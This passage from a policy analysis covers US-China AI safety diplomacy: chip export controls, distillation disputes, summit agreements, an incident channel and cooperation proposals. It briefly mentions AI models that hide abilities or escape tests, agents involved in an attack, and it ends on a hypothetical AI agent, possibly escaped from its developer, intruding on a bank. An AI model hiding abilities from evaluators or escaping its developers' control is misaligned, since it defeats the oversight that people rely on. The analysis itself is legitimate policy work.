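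In September, none of the critics quoted in these reports treated Amodei's warning about loss of control as a reason to think it unlikely. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that technology companies have strong reasons to make AI look more dangerous than it is. But he also said that long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously and that good governance means "ensuring that humans retain ultimate control". A commentary in the same newspaper, quoted by TRT Haber, claimed, against Amodei, that shutting China out of global innovation would make loss of control more likely.

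Concern about loss of control has also grown in China over the same four years in which Washington tightened the controls. Xi's public warning came in July 2026, and the third edition of TC260's framework followed in September. Concern might have grown faster without the controls, though this can't be tested. But if the controls had made Chinese experts dismiss the danger itself, concern should have grown much less than it did. The evidence fits a narrower effect, in which the controls reduce trust in American proposals but leave experts' own view of the danger mostly unchanged.

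### The distillation accusations

Export controls also help explain the dispute over distillation, which here means training a model on a rival's outputs. Distillation can let a developer reach the same level with less computing power than it would need alone, so a company that can't buy enough chips has more reason to use it. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that China seriously lags only in computing power, and he listed distillation among the methods Chinese laboratories use.

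American officials raised distillation with the CAC in July 2026, on the sidelines of a regional ministerial meeting in Chengdu, according to Olcott and colleagues. In September the National Security Agency and other agencies accused several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation and said that the Chinese government probably knew. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, described distillation as "a normal technical and commercial practice" and accused Washington of double standards. The ministry was answering the US government in a dispute unrelated to slowing AI down. Stan presents its statement as a reply to Amodei, but Global Times dates the statement to the Wednesday before Amodei's essay.

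The ministry both denies the accusation and defends distillation as normal. If it is normal, Chinese companies presumably do it, and the disagreement is about whether they had permission and on what scale they did it. Mallaby, who regards China as a competitor close to being an enemy, isn't sure that distillation is stealing either.

Sun Chenghao of CISS told Olcott and colleagues that claims that Chinese models owe their progress to distilling American ones create security fears and political pressure, which hinder cooperation on advanced technology. In the remarks they report, he does not address whether the claims are true. Accurate claims could have the same effect, so his point gives Washington reason to expect that such a complaint will make safety talks harder, but no reason to drop one it can prove.

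The difficulty is partly practical. Researchers who want to compare safety tests have to discuss how models respond to difficult questions, and an American company that believes Chinese laboratories are harvesting its models' answers will be nervous about that conversation. The first episode of Tsinghua CISS's podcast, *Between Rivalry and Risks* (2026), released in the week of the May summit, had already included a segment on shared risks "under the shadow of chip export controls" and a later one on distillation.

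### Do scarce chips crowd out safety?

The evidence that chip shortages reduce safety work comes mainly from people who are short of chips, such as those Graylin spoke to in Shanghai. Their claim is plausible, because testing an agent thoroughly can mean running it thousands of times. However, while the controls cause the shortage, the amount of testing also depends on how managers divide the remaining chips. For example, a laboratory with 10,000 chips might use 3% of them, or 300, for safety tests. If the controls halved its supply, it could keep the same share and test with 150, cut other work and keep all 300, or protect its training runs and possibly stop testing altogether.

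Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. Yet Amodei thinks that American companies, including his own, are moving too fast for their safety work to keep up. Having more chips evidently doesn't free a company from competition. If Chinese companies were given more chips, they might do more safety testing, or they might just build larger models.

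Developers' attention is also limited. An investor in two Chinese model developers told Olcott and colleagues that everyone was concentrating on improving capabilities and solving urgent problems. Export controls may be among those problems, but the investor didn't blame them. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose blog post ChinaTalk translated, writes kernels, the low-level code that gets the most out of a chip, which is an especially valuable skill at a company with too few chips. But he says he keeps working because of what other companies would do if he stopped, a reason an engineer in San Francisco could also give.

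The chip shortage is a reasonable explanation for some missing tests, but it does little to explain the missing reporting rules, because reporting a dangerous incident takes hardly any chips.

### Does Beijing make relief a condition of talks?

Chinese officials have asked for relief from the export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Chinese delegation to the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, wanted the controls lifted. But the events of November 2026 are the best evidence that Beijing doesn't make relief a condition for talks.

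The rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the same day Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Global Times (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries had opposed the rule, but that Xi still asked for more coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. This suggests that Beijing had not made relief from export controls a condition of discussing safety.

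Beijing seems to have looked for leverage outside AI safety talks. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides couldn't settle the dispute. China had also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that suspension was due to end later that month. Minerals are a much stronger bargaining tool than a meeting about AI safety, because American manufacturers need them right away.

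Xi's statement is limited evidence, because a promise to communicate commits China to very little and he had other reasons to value the relationship with Trump. Beijing could still demand relief from export controls if Washington asked for a major concession, such as no longer releasing powerful open-weight models. The Shenzhen meeting shows that China will talk about AI safety without that relief, but nobody yet knows whether it would sign a demanding agreement without it.

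Chinese officials who hoped to trade safety commitments for chips would have a reason to hide how worried they are, because Washington would offer less for commitments China already wanted to make. This would be the most direct way for export controls to distort the official ranking of risks. But Xi Jinping has warned foreign audiences about loss of control, which would undercut that strategy. The experts don't bargain this way either. In her May article, Xiao asked Washington for "a shift in mindset" and proposed exchanges on safety testing and communication about incidents, without asking for chips in return.

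### Do the controls buy time or speed up self-reliance?

American supporters of the controls think the controls make the world safer by keeping countries they trust ahead in AI. Anthropic argues in a paper on two possible futures for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and will keep their advantage in computing power unless they squander it. After DeepSeek surprised the industry in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the controls had become "more existentially important", according to 404 Media. He argued that if China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, and China might then take a commanding lead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses.

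Astral Codex Ten puts the American advantage in computing power at roughly one to two years of progress, far more than Mallaby's six months. The figures measure different things, since a country can get closer than its hardware suggests by using fewer chips more cleverly or distilling someone else's model. On the longer estimate, the controls could allow just about enough time for the slowdown Amodei wants. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks even this would be far too short. He believes making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. He would resort to slowing China down only if negotiations failed.

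All of this assumes that Americans use the time for safety. A two-year lead makes nobody safer if the leading companies use it to get further ahead. The November rule does not guarantee how they will use it, and the president has rejected slowing down. Apart from any question of national pride, this is probably the strongest reason for a Chinese expert who fears loss of control to oppose the export controls.

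The Chinese counter-argument is that restrictions push the country to make its own chips. Xi's speech to the Politburo in April 2025 already stressed self-reliance. China Daily claims that American curbs have failed and points to DeepSeek and Kimi K3, which perform well at low cost. Those models show that Chinese developers are resourceful, but they don't show that the controls made them better or that China can do without foreign chips. Brussels Report cites a Reuters investigation into a Shenzhen laboratory that built a prototype of the machine needed to make the most advanced chips. Western companies had thought such a prototype was many years away, though it is still far from factory production. China was also investing heavily in its own chip industry before October 2022, so the controls can at most have sped up an existing policy.

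Both arguments could be right over different periods. The controls may slow Chinese AI for several years and also bring forward the day when China no longer needs American chips.

### Trading chips for safety

Mallaby supported the US export controls in January 2023. He changed his mind after an eight-day book tour of China in 2026, where he had about 30 conversations about AI. Friends who had worked in the Biden administration had told him that the Chinese didn't care about safety, but people at research institutes and technology companies raised it before he did. He argued in a *New York Times* article that the controls had failed because China had powerful AI anyway. His Chinese translator had warned him that safety was a conversation among the elite and that the party had little wish to do anything except accelerate AI development.

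Mallaby told The Wire China that removing or loosening the controls would be "a trade worth considering" if it secured an agreement on safety. He has in mind something like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both governments would review powerful models before release, much as regulators review new medicines, and ban open-weight releases of the most dangerous ones. He is thinking mainly of criminals and terrorists, who could do great harm with an open-weight model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. A Chinese promise to withhold such a model would do more to protect Americans from them than a six-month lead over China.

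Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, rejects any "chips for safety" deal. He spends only a few lines on it, but the rest of his article suggests a reason. He thinks both countries now accept that the most extreme risks are real and that managing them is in their own interest. If so, the United States shouldn't have to offer China chips in return. He told Olcott and colleagues in September that the growing risks would force both governments to look for common ground.

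Mallaby's own evidence partly supports Singer. The head of a Chinese AI company told him he wasn't sure how much longer the company could keep publishing its weights. Mallaby also expects China to restrict Mythos-like models at home to protect its own internet. If so, the US would be trading chips for restrictions that China was going to impose anyway. Mallaby answers that China might protect itself and still let companies export the weights, since its rivals would suffer some of the damage abroad. That is possible, but a published model would be very hard to keep out of China too.

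Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at the White House and is now Mallaby's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, objects that the controls will matter more as models need more computing power. If he is right, Washington should wait to trade them, because the same concession will be worth more in a few years. But if the controls are losing their force because China is learning to make its own chips, Washington should trade them soon, while Beijing still wants relief. The public evidence doesn't show which view is right. Washington also weakened its position in January 2026, when it moved to allow H200 sales, apparently without asking for anything on safety. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei, who opposes such sales, compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

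A trade of chips for safety commitments would be hard to enforce even if both governments wanted it. China could keep the chips after breaking its promises, and the United States might not find out for months that a laboratory had skipped its tests. Renting computing power would be safer than selling chips, because the owner of a data centre in Singapore can cut off a customer overnight. The November rule restricts this kind of access, but The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will decide on licences case by case. Washington could therefore offer Chinese companies rented computing power in return for safety tests, and withdraw it if the tests stopped. Beijing might not want this, since Chinese developers would depend on a supply that Washington could cut off at any time.

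## What happened when the two governments discussed AI risk?

Official talks on AI risk began in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping held a summit in Woodside, near San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious at the summit about setting up an emergency line for AI. The two governments have discussed AI several times since, and their accounts of the results often differ.

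| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | The Chinese side treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls | The two sides discussed risks and governance, and China objected to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks will aim to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists | The governments will open a dialogue on AI, with no agenda given |
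| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People must be involved in military decisions | The two sides should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

### Geneva, May 2024

Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and a senior foreign ministry diplomat led the Chinese one. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes but were soon disappointed. The Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the discussion to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back.

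Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally suspect "a trap" when Americans propose limits on any capability. He also thought they were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so loss of control seemed abstract to them and not very relevant to how China was using AI.

The foreign ministry confirmed at the time that China had objected to American restrictions on its AI, but also said that both governments recognised AI's risks as well as its opportunities. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, calls the meeting "a cautious but meaningful step" and doesn't mention a quarrel. Diplomatic language like this could describe a good meeting or a bad one. Both sides confirm the complaint about restrictions, but the evidence for the dismissal of runaway AI is what participants, probably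 Americans, remembered two years later.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese government is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. He says that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China isn't behind by choice. The Los Angeles Times reports that China won concessions in earlier negotiations, such as those over joining the World Trade Organization, by presenting itself as less developed. If the Chinese delegation hoped to do the same with AI, it would have had a reason to play down the danger.

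But the officials in Geneva may have meant what they said. Eighteen months later, CAICT also gave loss of control a fairly low priority in a report unrelated to negotiations with the United States. Some Chinese scientists did not share the delegation's view. Andrew Yao and others had presented their red lines to senior officials in Beijing two months before the Geneva talks.

### The nuclear agreement of November 2024

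Biden and Xi met in Lima six months after Geneva and agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under this agreement, a military could still use AI to search satellite images for missile launches, as long as a person decides whether to fire. The Los Angeles Times's description of the agreement as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons is therefore too broad. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that some uses may be beneficial.

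The agreement probably succeeded because it required so little. Neither government was known to want a machine to launch its missiles, so neither had to give anything up. The agreement didn't limit commercial models, require inspections, or address chips. The two sides also didn't have to agree about AGI. Even a crude program could start a nuclear war if a government let it fire missiles, so an official who considered runaway AI a theoretical concern could still support the rule.

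These features also limit what the agreement can do. Nobody outside a government can check how it would decide to use nuclear weapons, since such procedures are among its best-kept secrets. The agreement doesn't prevent a faulty warning system from misleading the person in charge either. A president with ten minutes to respond to a reported attack would make the decision but depend on the system for the facts.

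Sullivan saw the agreement mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He advised Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but they showed little interest. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, both governments said they would pursue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI, according to Sun, but they didn't formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

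### Beijing, May 2026

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had alarmed both governments and revived the idea of an emergency channel between them. But just before Trump's visit to Beijing, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington said that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks, because they thought the United States had to win the AI race.

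The two presidents agreed to open a dialogue during the visit of 13–15 May. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* compares the two governments' accounts. China's foreign ministry reported a "constructive exchange" on AI but gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. He counted these "AI protocols" among the visit's three main achievements, along with talks on trade and investment.

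Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested a wider agenda before the summit. He wanted the two countries to "check brakes before setting off", which could cover loss of control over AI as well as crime. Bessent's agenda was awkward for China because many of the best models that criminals can download are Chinese.

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen.

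### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade negotiations, finally discussed AI in New York in September, during their eighth round of trade talks. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that a commerce ministry briefing on 24 September named both men as leaders of the AI discussion. The ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to the English wording in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The qualifier is needed because the first official dialogue on AI had been in Geneva.

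The ministry listed the trade subjects, including tariff cuts and new boards for trade and investment, but didn't report what the two men had said about AI. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that they discussed AI's potential risks and public benefits and agreed on a channel for major incidents and another round of talks by the end of the year. It gives no source for this.

Xi arrived in Washington that week for a three-day summit. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) reports that Xi asked for safeguards and human control of AI, while Trump resisted curbs. The two sides had taken roughly opposite positions in Geneva, where the Americans raised the risk of runaway AI and the Chinese dismissed it.

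The White House announced the incident channel on Friday 25 September, and ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Beijing did not immediately comment. By Saturday the two governments had confirmed it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Both governments also promised to speed up separate work on crisis communication between their militaries. The White House said the next high-level exchange on the risks and benefits of advanced AI would take place by November.

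The two governments use different names for the talks. According to the White House, the presidents agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, Reuters reported in September. China's statement, quoted in The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026), calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

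The American name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI. When Bessent warns of "SI-based" attacks, he means attacks that use existing Chinese models. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" may therefore never cover the future systems that Zeng Yi means by the term. The Chinese name is less dramatic but no more informative about the agenda.

It is also unclear how the incident channel will work. Bessent has said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that no public statement explains who will staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. The governments haven't said publicly which incidents count as serious either.

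Governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of. OpenAI took a week to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so even a perfect channel between governments could not have carried that warning during the week. China's main AI rules don't require developers to report such incidents, so Beijing might never learn of one.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to protect against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. This agenda was wider than the one he had described in May, and closer to what Chinese safety experts want.

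Three days later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi also asked for more dialogue on AI when he met American visitors in Beijing. *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a report by Vietnam's national radio broadcaster, VOV, adds that he opposed turning technology into a security and political issue. The US government tightened its chip rules again three days after he spoke.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview.

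When describing the agreement, Bessent said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first would forbid a ship's defences from shooting down an incoming missile by themselves, while the second might allow that and much more, depending on what counts as major. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike.

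VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's account says the two sides should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it doesn't mention the military. In Lima, by contrast, both governments had put the nuclear agreement in writing.

Bessent may have been right despite Beijing's silence. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 had already called for people to control weapons, so Xi could have accepted such a rule without changing his policy. Xi might also have made a general remark about human control that Bessent reported as something more definite. Until Beijing confirms the military agreement, it is safer to treat it as an American claim. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found on 28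 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

Trump's own remarks were vague. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to China's government, quotes him as saying that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He didn't say what the guardrails were. But VOA reports that he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the summit. He may accept a few light rules agreed with Xi but none from an international body.

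The round of talks that the White House had promised by November may not have happened on time. On 21 November, United Daily News wrote that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November and had been working on the agenda and participant list. No other report seems to confirm that date, which was a strange choice for American officials because it was the day after Thanksgiving. Neither government appears to have announced by 28 November that the round took place.

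### What changed between 2024 and 2026?

Mythos best explains why the talks resumed when they did. The US administration had ignored Sullivan's advice, but within weeks of the model's appearance it was looking for a channel. Remler says that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". According to Concordia AI, the Chinese security think tank CICIR cited Mythos in an essay published on the first day of Trump's visit to Beijing. CICIR warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules.

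However, officials in both countries were alarmed mainly by what hackers could do with Mythos. A Chinese official who ranked cyberattacks above loss of control in 2024 could therefore support the 2026 talks without changing that ranking.

American priorities had also moved closer to China's. Biden's officials went to Geneva to discuss runaway AI, while Trump's officials initially wanted to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Chinese security officials already worried about hackers, so Bessent didn't need to persuade them that the danger was real. He added testing and human judgment to the agenda after the two sides had started talking.

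It is harder to tell how much China's priorities changed. Xi called for measures against loss of control in July 2026, two months after Beijing agreed to the dialogue, so the speech can't have caused the agreement, though it may have reflected a change that began earlier. Xi had seemed to want an emergency line in 2023, before his officials dismissed runaway AI in Geneva. The clearest difference is that he now raises human control of AI with the American president himself. He risks little by doing so while Trump refuses to accept curbs, because nobody is asking China to accept them either.

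The evidence suggests that the US government became willing to talk because of a more capable AI model, and that its narrower agenda made it easy for the Chinese government to agree. Growing Chinese concern about losing control of AI may have helped, but the talks could have resumed without it.

One disagreement from Geneva remains. The Los Angeles Times points out that American companies are the ones racing to build AGI, so Chinese officials can argue that Americans should be responsible for keeping it under control. Bessent, by contrast, told CNBC that the dangerous models are the Chinese ones used in cyberattacks, and that American laboratories protect the United States by staying ahead. Each government can therefore support AI safety while expecting the other to do most of the slowing down.

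### Trade officials as hosts

He Lifeng and Bessent are much more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, and they already meet regularly. They can also organise meetings quickly through their trade mechanism. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that a new working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, less than a week after the Shenzhen summit. Farm trade is an easier subject than AI, though. George Chen, a consultant quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), thinks the two governments may want to begin with something simple to build trust.

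Washington also put its trade negotiator in charge, and both governments may have used the channel that was working best, so the choice of hosts doesn't show that Beijing considers AI risk mainly an economic matter. But the choice could affect what the talks achieve.

Trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, which makes sense for tariffs but much less for accident warnings. If a Chinese model were attacking American hospitals, Beijing would have good reason to tell Washington at once, even if Washington had offered nothing in return. But an official who also has to negotiate over soybeans and minerals may be tempted to withhold the warning until Washington offers something for it.

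The talks may also lack expertise. The two governments have named the leaders of the AI discussion, but not the specialists who advise them. Without specialists, He and Bessent could agree to exchange testing methods but would struggle to judge whether those methods work.

The two governments are also working on military crisis communication, but separately from the AI channel. Xiao Qian fears a malfunction that looks like a deliberate attack, and if it involved a military system, it would fall under both. The public statements don't specify which channel a government should use in that case, and even an hour's delay while it decided could matter.

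Trade disputes could also interrupt the AI talks. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes the situation at the end of November, with the current trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and China's commerce ministry reserved the right to respond. The ministry had just extended its suspension of the ban on selling gallium and other minerals to the United States, but only until 27 January. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the trade talks broke down before then, Bessent and He would have to decide whether to keep meeting about AI, and neither government has said that they would.

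## Which forms of US-China safety cooperation fit both countries' priorities?

Proposals for cooperation on AI safety range from an emergency contact to a joint slowdown of AI development. The two governments can take up the more modest ones without agreeing on how dangerous AGI is. A Chinese official who worries about hackers and an American who worries about superintelligence can support the same agreement if each gets something from it. They may find it harder to settle what each side would have to reveal and what it would lose if the other broke its word.

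| Proposal | Risk addressed | American interest | Chinese interest | What each side must disclose | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | An AI accident that spreads or looks like an attack | Stopping attacks on American systems, including those that use Chinese models | Stopping attacks on Chinese systems and avoiding retaliation for an accident | That an incident has happened, with enough detail to trace it | No public agreement on which incidents count |
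| Exchange of evaluation methods | Models that hide abilities or escape from tests | Safer Chinese models, and knowledge of how China tests them | Better tests, and a say in international methods | How a test works, but not a model's weights | American fear of helping a rival, Chinese fear of American standards |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Keeping powerful models, many of them Chinese, from criminals | Protecting infrastructure and public order | Which models have dangerous skills, and who can use them | China's support for open-weight models |
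| Detailed rules for AI near nuclear command | A nuclear launch after an AI error | Avoiding accidental nuclear war | The same | Little for general principles, military secrets for precise ones | Secrecy about nuclear forces |
| Joint slowdown | Loss of control | More time for safety research, though Trump rejects a slowdown | More time, if the terms don't keep China behind | Large training runs, chips and data centres | Difficulty of checking compliance |

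The governments have already agreed to set up an incident channel and to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people.

### What Xiao, Sun and Cai propose

Xiao Qian wants to start with narrow problems where the two countries' interests clearly overlap. She thinks sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic while distrust is so deep, and points out that Washington and Moscow set up hotlines at the height of the Cold War. In May she suggested comparing safety evaluation methods, agreeing on terminology, and running joint or separate exercises on system failures that look like attacks.

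By September, Xiao had sorted her ideas into three kinds of risk taken from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts. To counter misuse by non-state actors, the governments could identify critical infrastructure that needs protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. To address malfunctions, a joint technical working group could meet regularly to discuss pre-release testing and incident reporting. The third kind, systemic risks, includes jobs, education and the protection of children. Xiao thinks this may be the least politically sensitive subject, and she is probably right, but an agreement about children and chatbots would not address loss of control.

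Xiao also asks governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Washington imposed new ones before the Shenzhen summit, and the meeting still went ahead. Talks can evidently start without this restraint, though they may achieve less. Xiao criticises Beijing too, for still not having publicly set out an agenda for the dialogue in September, which left Americans to propose much of it.

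Sun Chenghao suggests building on the 2024 nuclear agreement by persuading other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt the same principle. He would also extend it to other strategic weapons once experts have worked out which ones. He wants experts to divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and look for the risks of using AI at each one. He rejects a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, a rush into substantive military talks or technical cooperation, and a "G2" in which China and the United States would run AI governance between them.

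The steps matter because the person who makes the final decision may depend on faulty AI earlier in the process. For example, one program might find a possible missile launch in satellite images and another might estimate whether it is real. A more precise rule might require an officer to look at the original images before the estimate reaches the president. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He added that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war are still lacking. Chinese and American scholars could write some without revealing secrets by using invented countries and weapons.

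Sun's idea of including Russia may have become a little more realistic. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met during Trump's November trip. They agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A principle about AI would fit easily into those discussions.

Cai Cuihong is more concerned with the terms of cooperation. Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, sets out three principles:

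- **Reciprocity.** The two countries can exchange views on incident reports, model evaluation and the detection of deepfakes. China can't accept American test results as an international standard, or "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters".
- **Boundaries.** Talks can cover cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control in autonomous systems, critical infrastructure and AI in nuclear command. Safety should not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers.
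- **Openness.** The United Nations and developing countries should take part in making global rules, so Cai rejects a "closed club" of a few technological powers.

The limits Cai sets are as important as the topics she lists. She is willing to discuss loss of control, but she rules out some of the inspections that might show whether a developer was preventing it. Her principle of openness also suits product standards better than an emergency line between two governments. Countries that buy AI have a good claim to help write the standards, but the emergency line would be slower if dozens of other governments had to approve each call.

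### Where official documents overlap

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground more systematically. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They picked out 430 passages and labelled each with the risk or governance method it discussed. Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and discussed cases where their judgements differed.

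Overlap counted as strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if it also showed important differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing government, companies and experts together |
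| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; bias; weak cybersecurity; systems that fail in unusual conditions or that nobody can explain | Evaluations; simulated attacks; outside audits; registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Disclosure of information; risk assessments; liability; limits on inputs; pilot schemes |

Chemical weapons are an example of moderate overlap, since both countries paid attention to dangerous chemicals but asked different questions about them. CAICT tested whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals, but classed this as a content problem, alongside gambling and pornography. In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden asked how much a model would add to what a would-be weapon maker could already find on the internet. A model could pass CAICT's test by refusing to answer, but that would not settle Biden's question.

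Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese documents about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but much more discussion of this in the American ones. The comparison is now dated. The Chinese documents predate TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework and Xi's speech on human control, so a new count would probably find more concern in China. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order that Trump has since revoked.

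A more basic limit is that the method finds topics on which two sets of documents sound alike, and Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that these aren't necessarily the topics most worth discussing. Both countries want AI to be reliable, for example, but its buyers want that too, so talks on reliability may add little. According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, an expert panel that rated topics by both feasibility and value favoured a different list: AI's potential to help people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors, and nuclear risk. The documents Siddiqui and colleagues compared showed only moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, and their study had no category for nuclear command.

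Siddiqui and colleagues recommend government talks on testing dangerous models and keeping them from non-state actors, which is close to Xiao's first area. Much like Cai, they would keep national security out of separate talks on technical standards. But their categories could not capture Xiao's fear that one country will mistake the other's accident for an attack, because domestic rules are mostly about what companies do to users and rarely discuss how a foreign government might interpret a malfunction. Nearly everyone who writes about cooperation recommends an incident channel, but the weak overlap on disclosing information is a bad sign for one.

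### Dangerous capabilities and open models

Both governments can support keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists without limiting what they or their own companies build. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent discussed this aim in May and also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China.

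The two sides will find it harder to agree on what to do. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both countries want to stop the theft of model weights, but preventing theft doesn't help when a company publishes its weights. The most useful measure for open models would be to withhold the weights of those best at hacking. Xiao doesn't include this among the measures she suggests against non-state actors, although she mentions "responsible release practices" elsewhere. Cai warns against treating open-source models as a security problem. Their proposals therefore largely leave out the concession that would matter most to Washington.

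Both governments might accept a smaller step, such as asking their developers to delay publishing the weights of any model above a certain level of hacking skill, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Neither country would have to show the other its models. The delay would give software companies time to repair the flaws the model finds, though it would do little to protect a hospital that hasn't updated its computers in years.

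### An AI agent attacks a bank

A hypothetical attack illustrates the case for an incident channel. Suppose a bank in Shanghai notices an intruder in its payment system. The intruder tries thousands of approaches an hour, changes tactics within seconds when the bank blocks one, and writes notes to itself in English. Much of the traffic comes from rented servers in Virginia. Investigators think the intruder is an AI agent, but they can't tell whether it belongs to a criminal, an American intelligence agency, or a company that lost control of it during a test.

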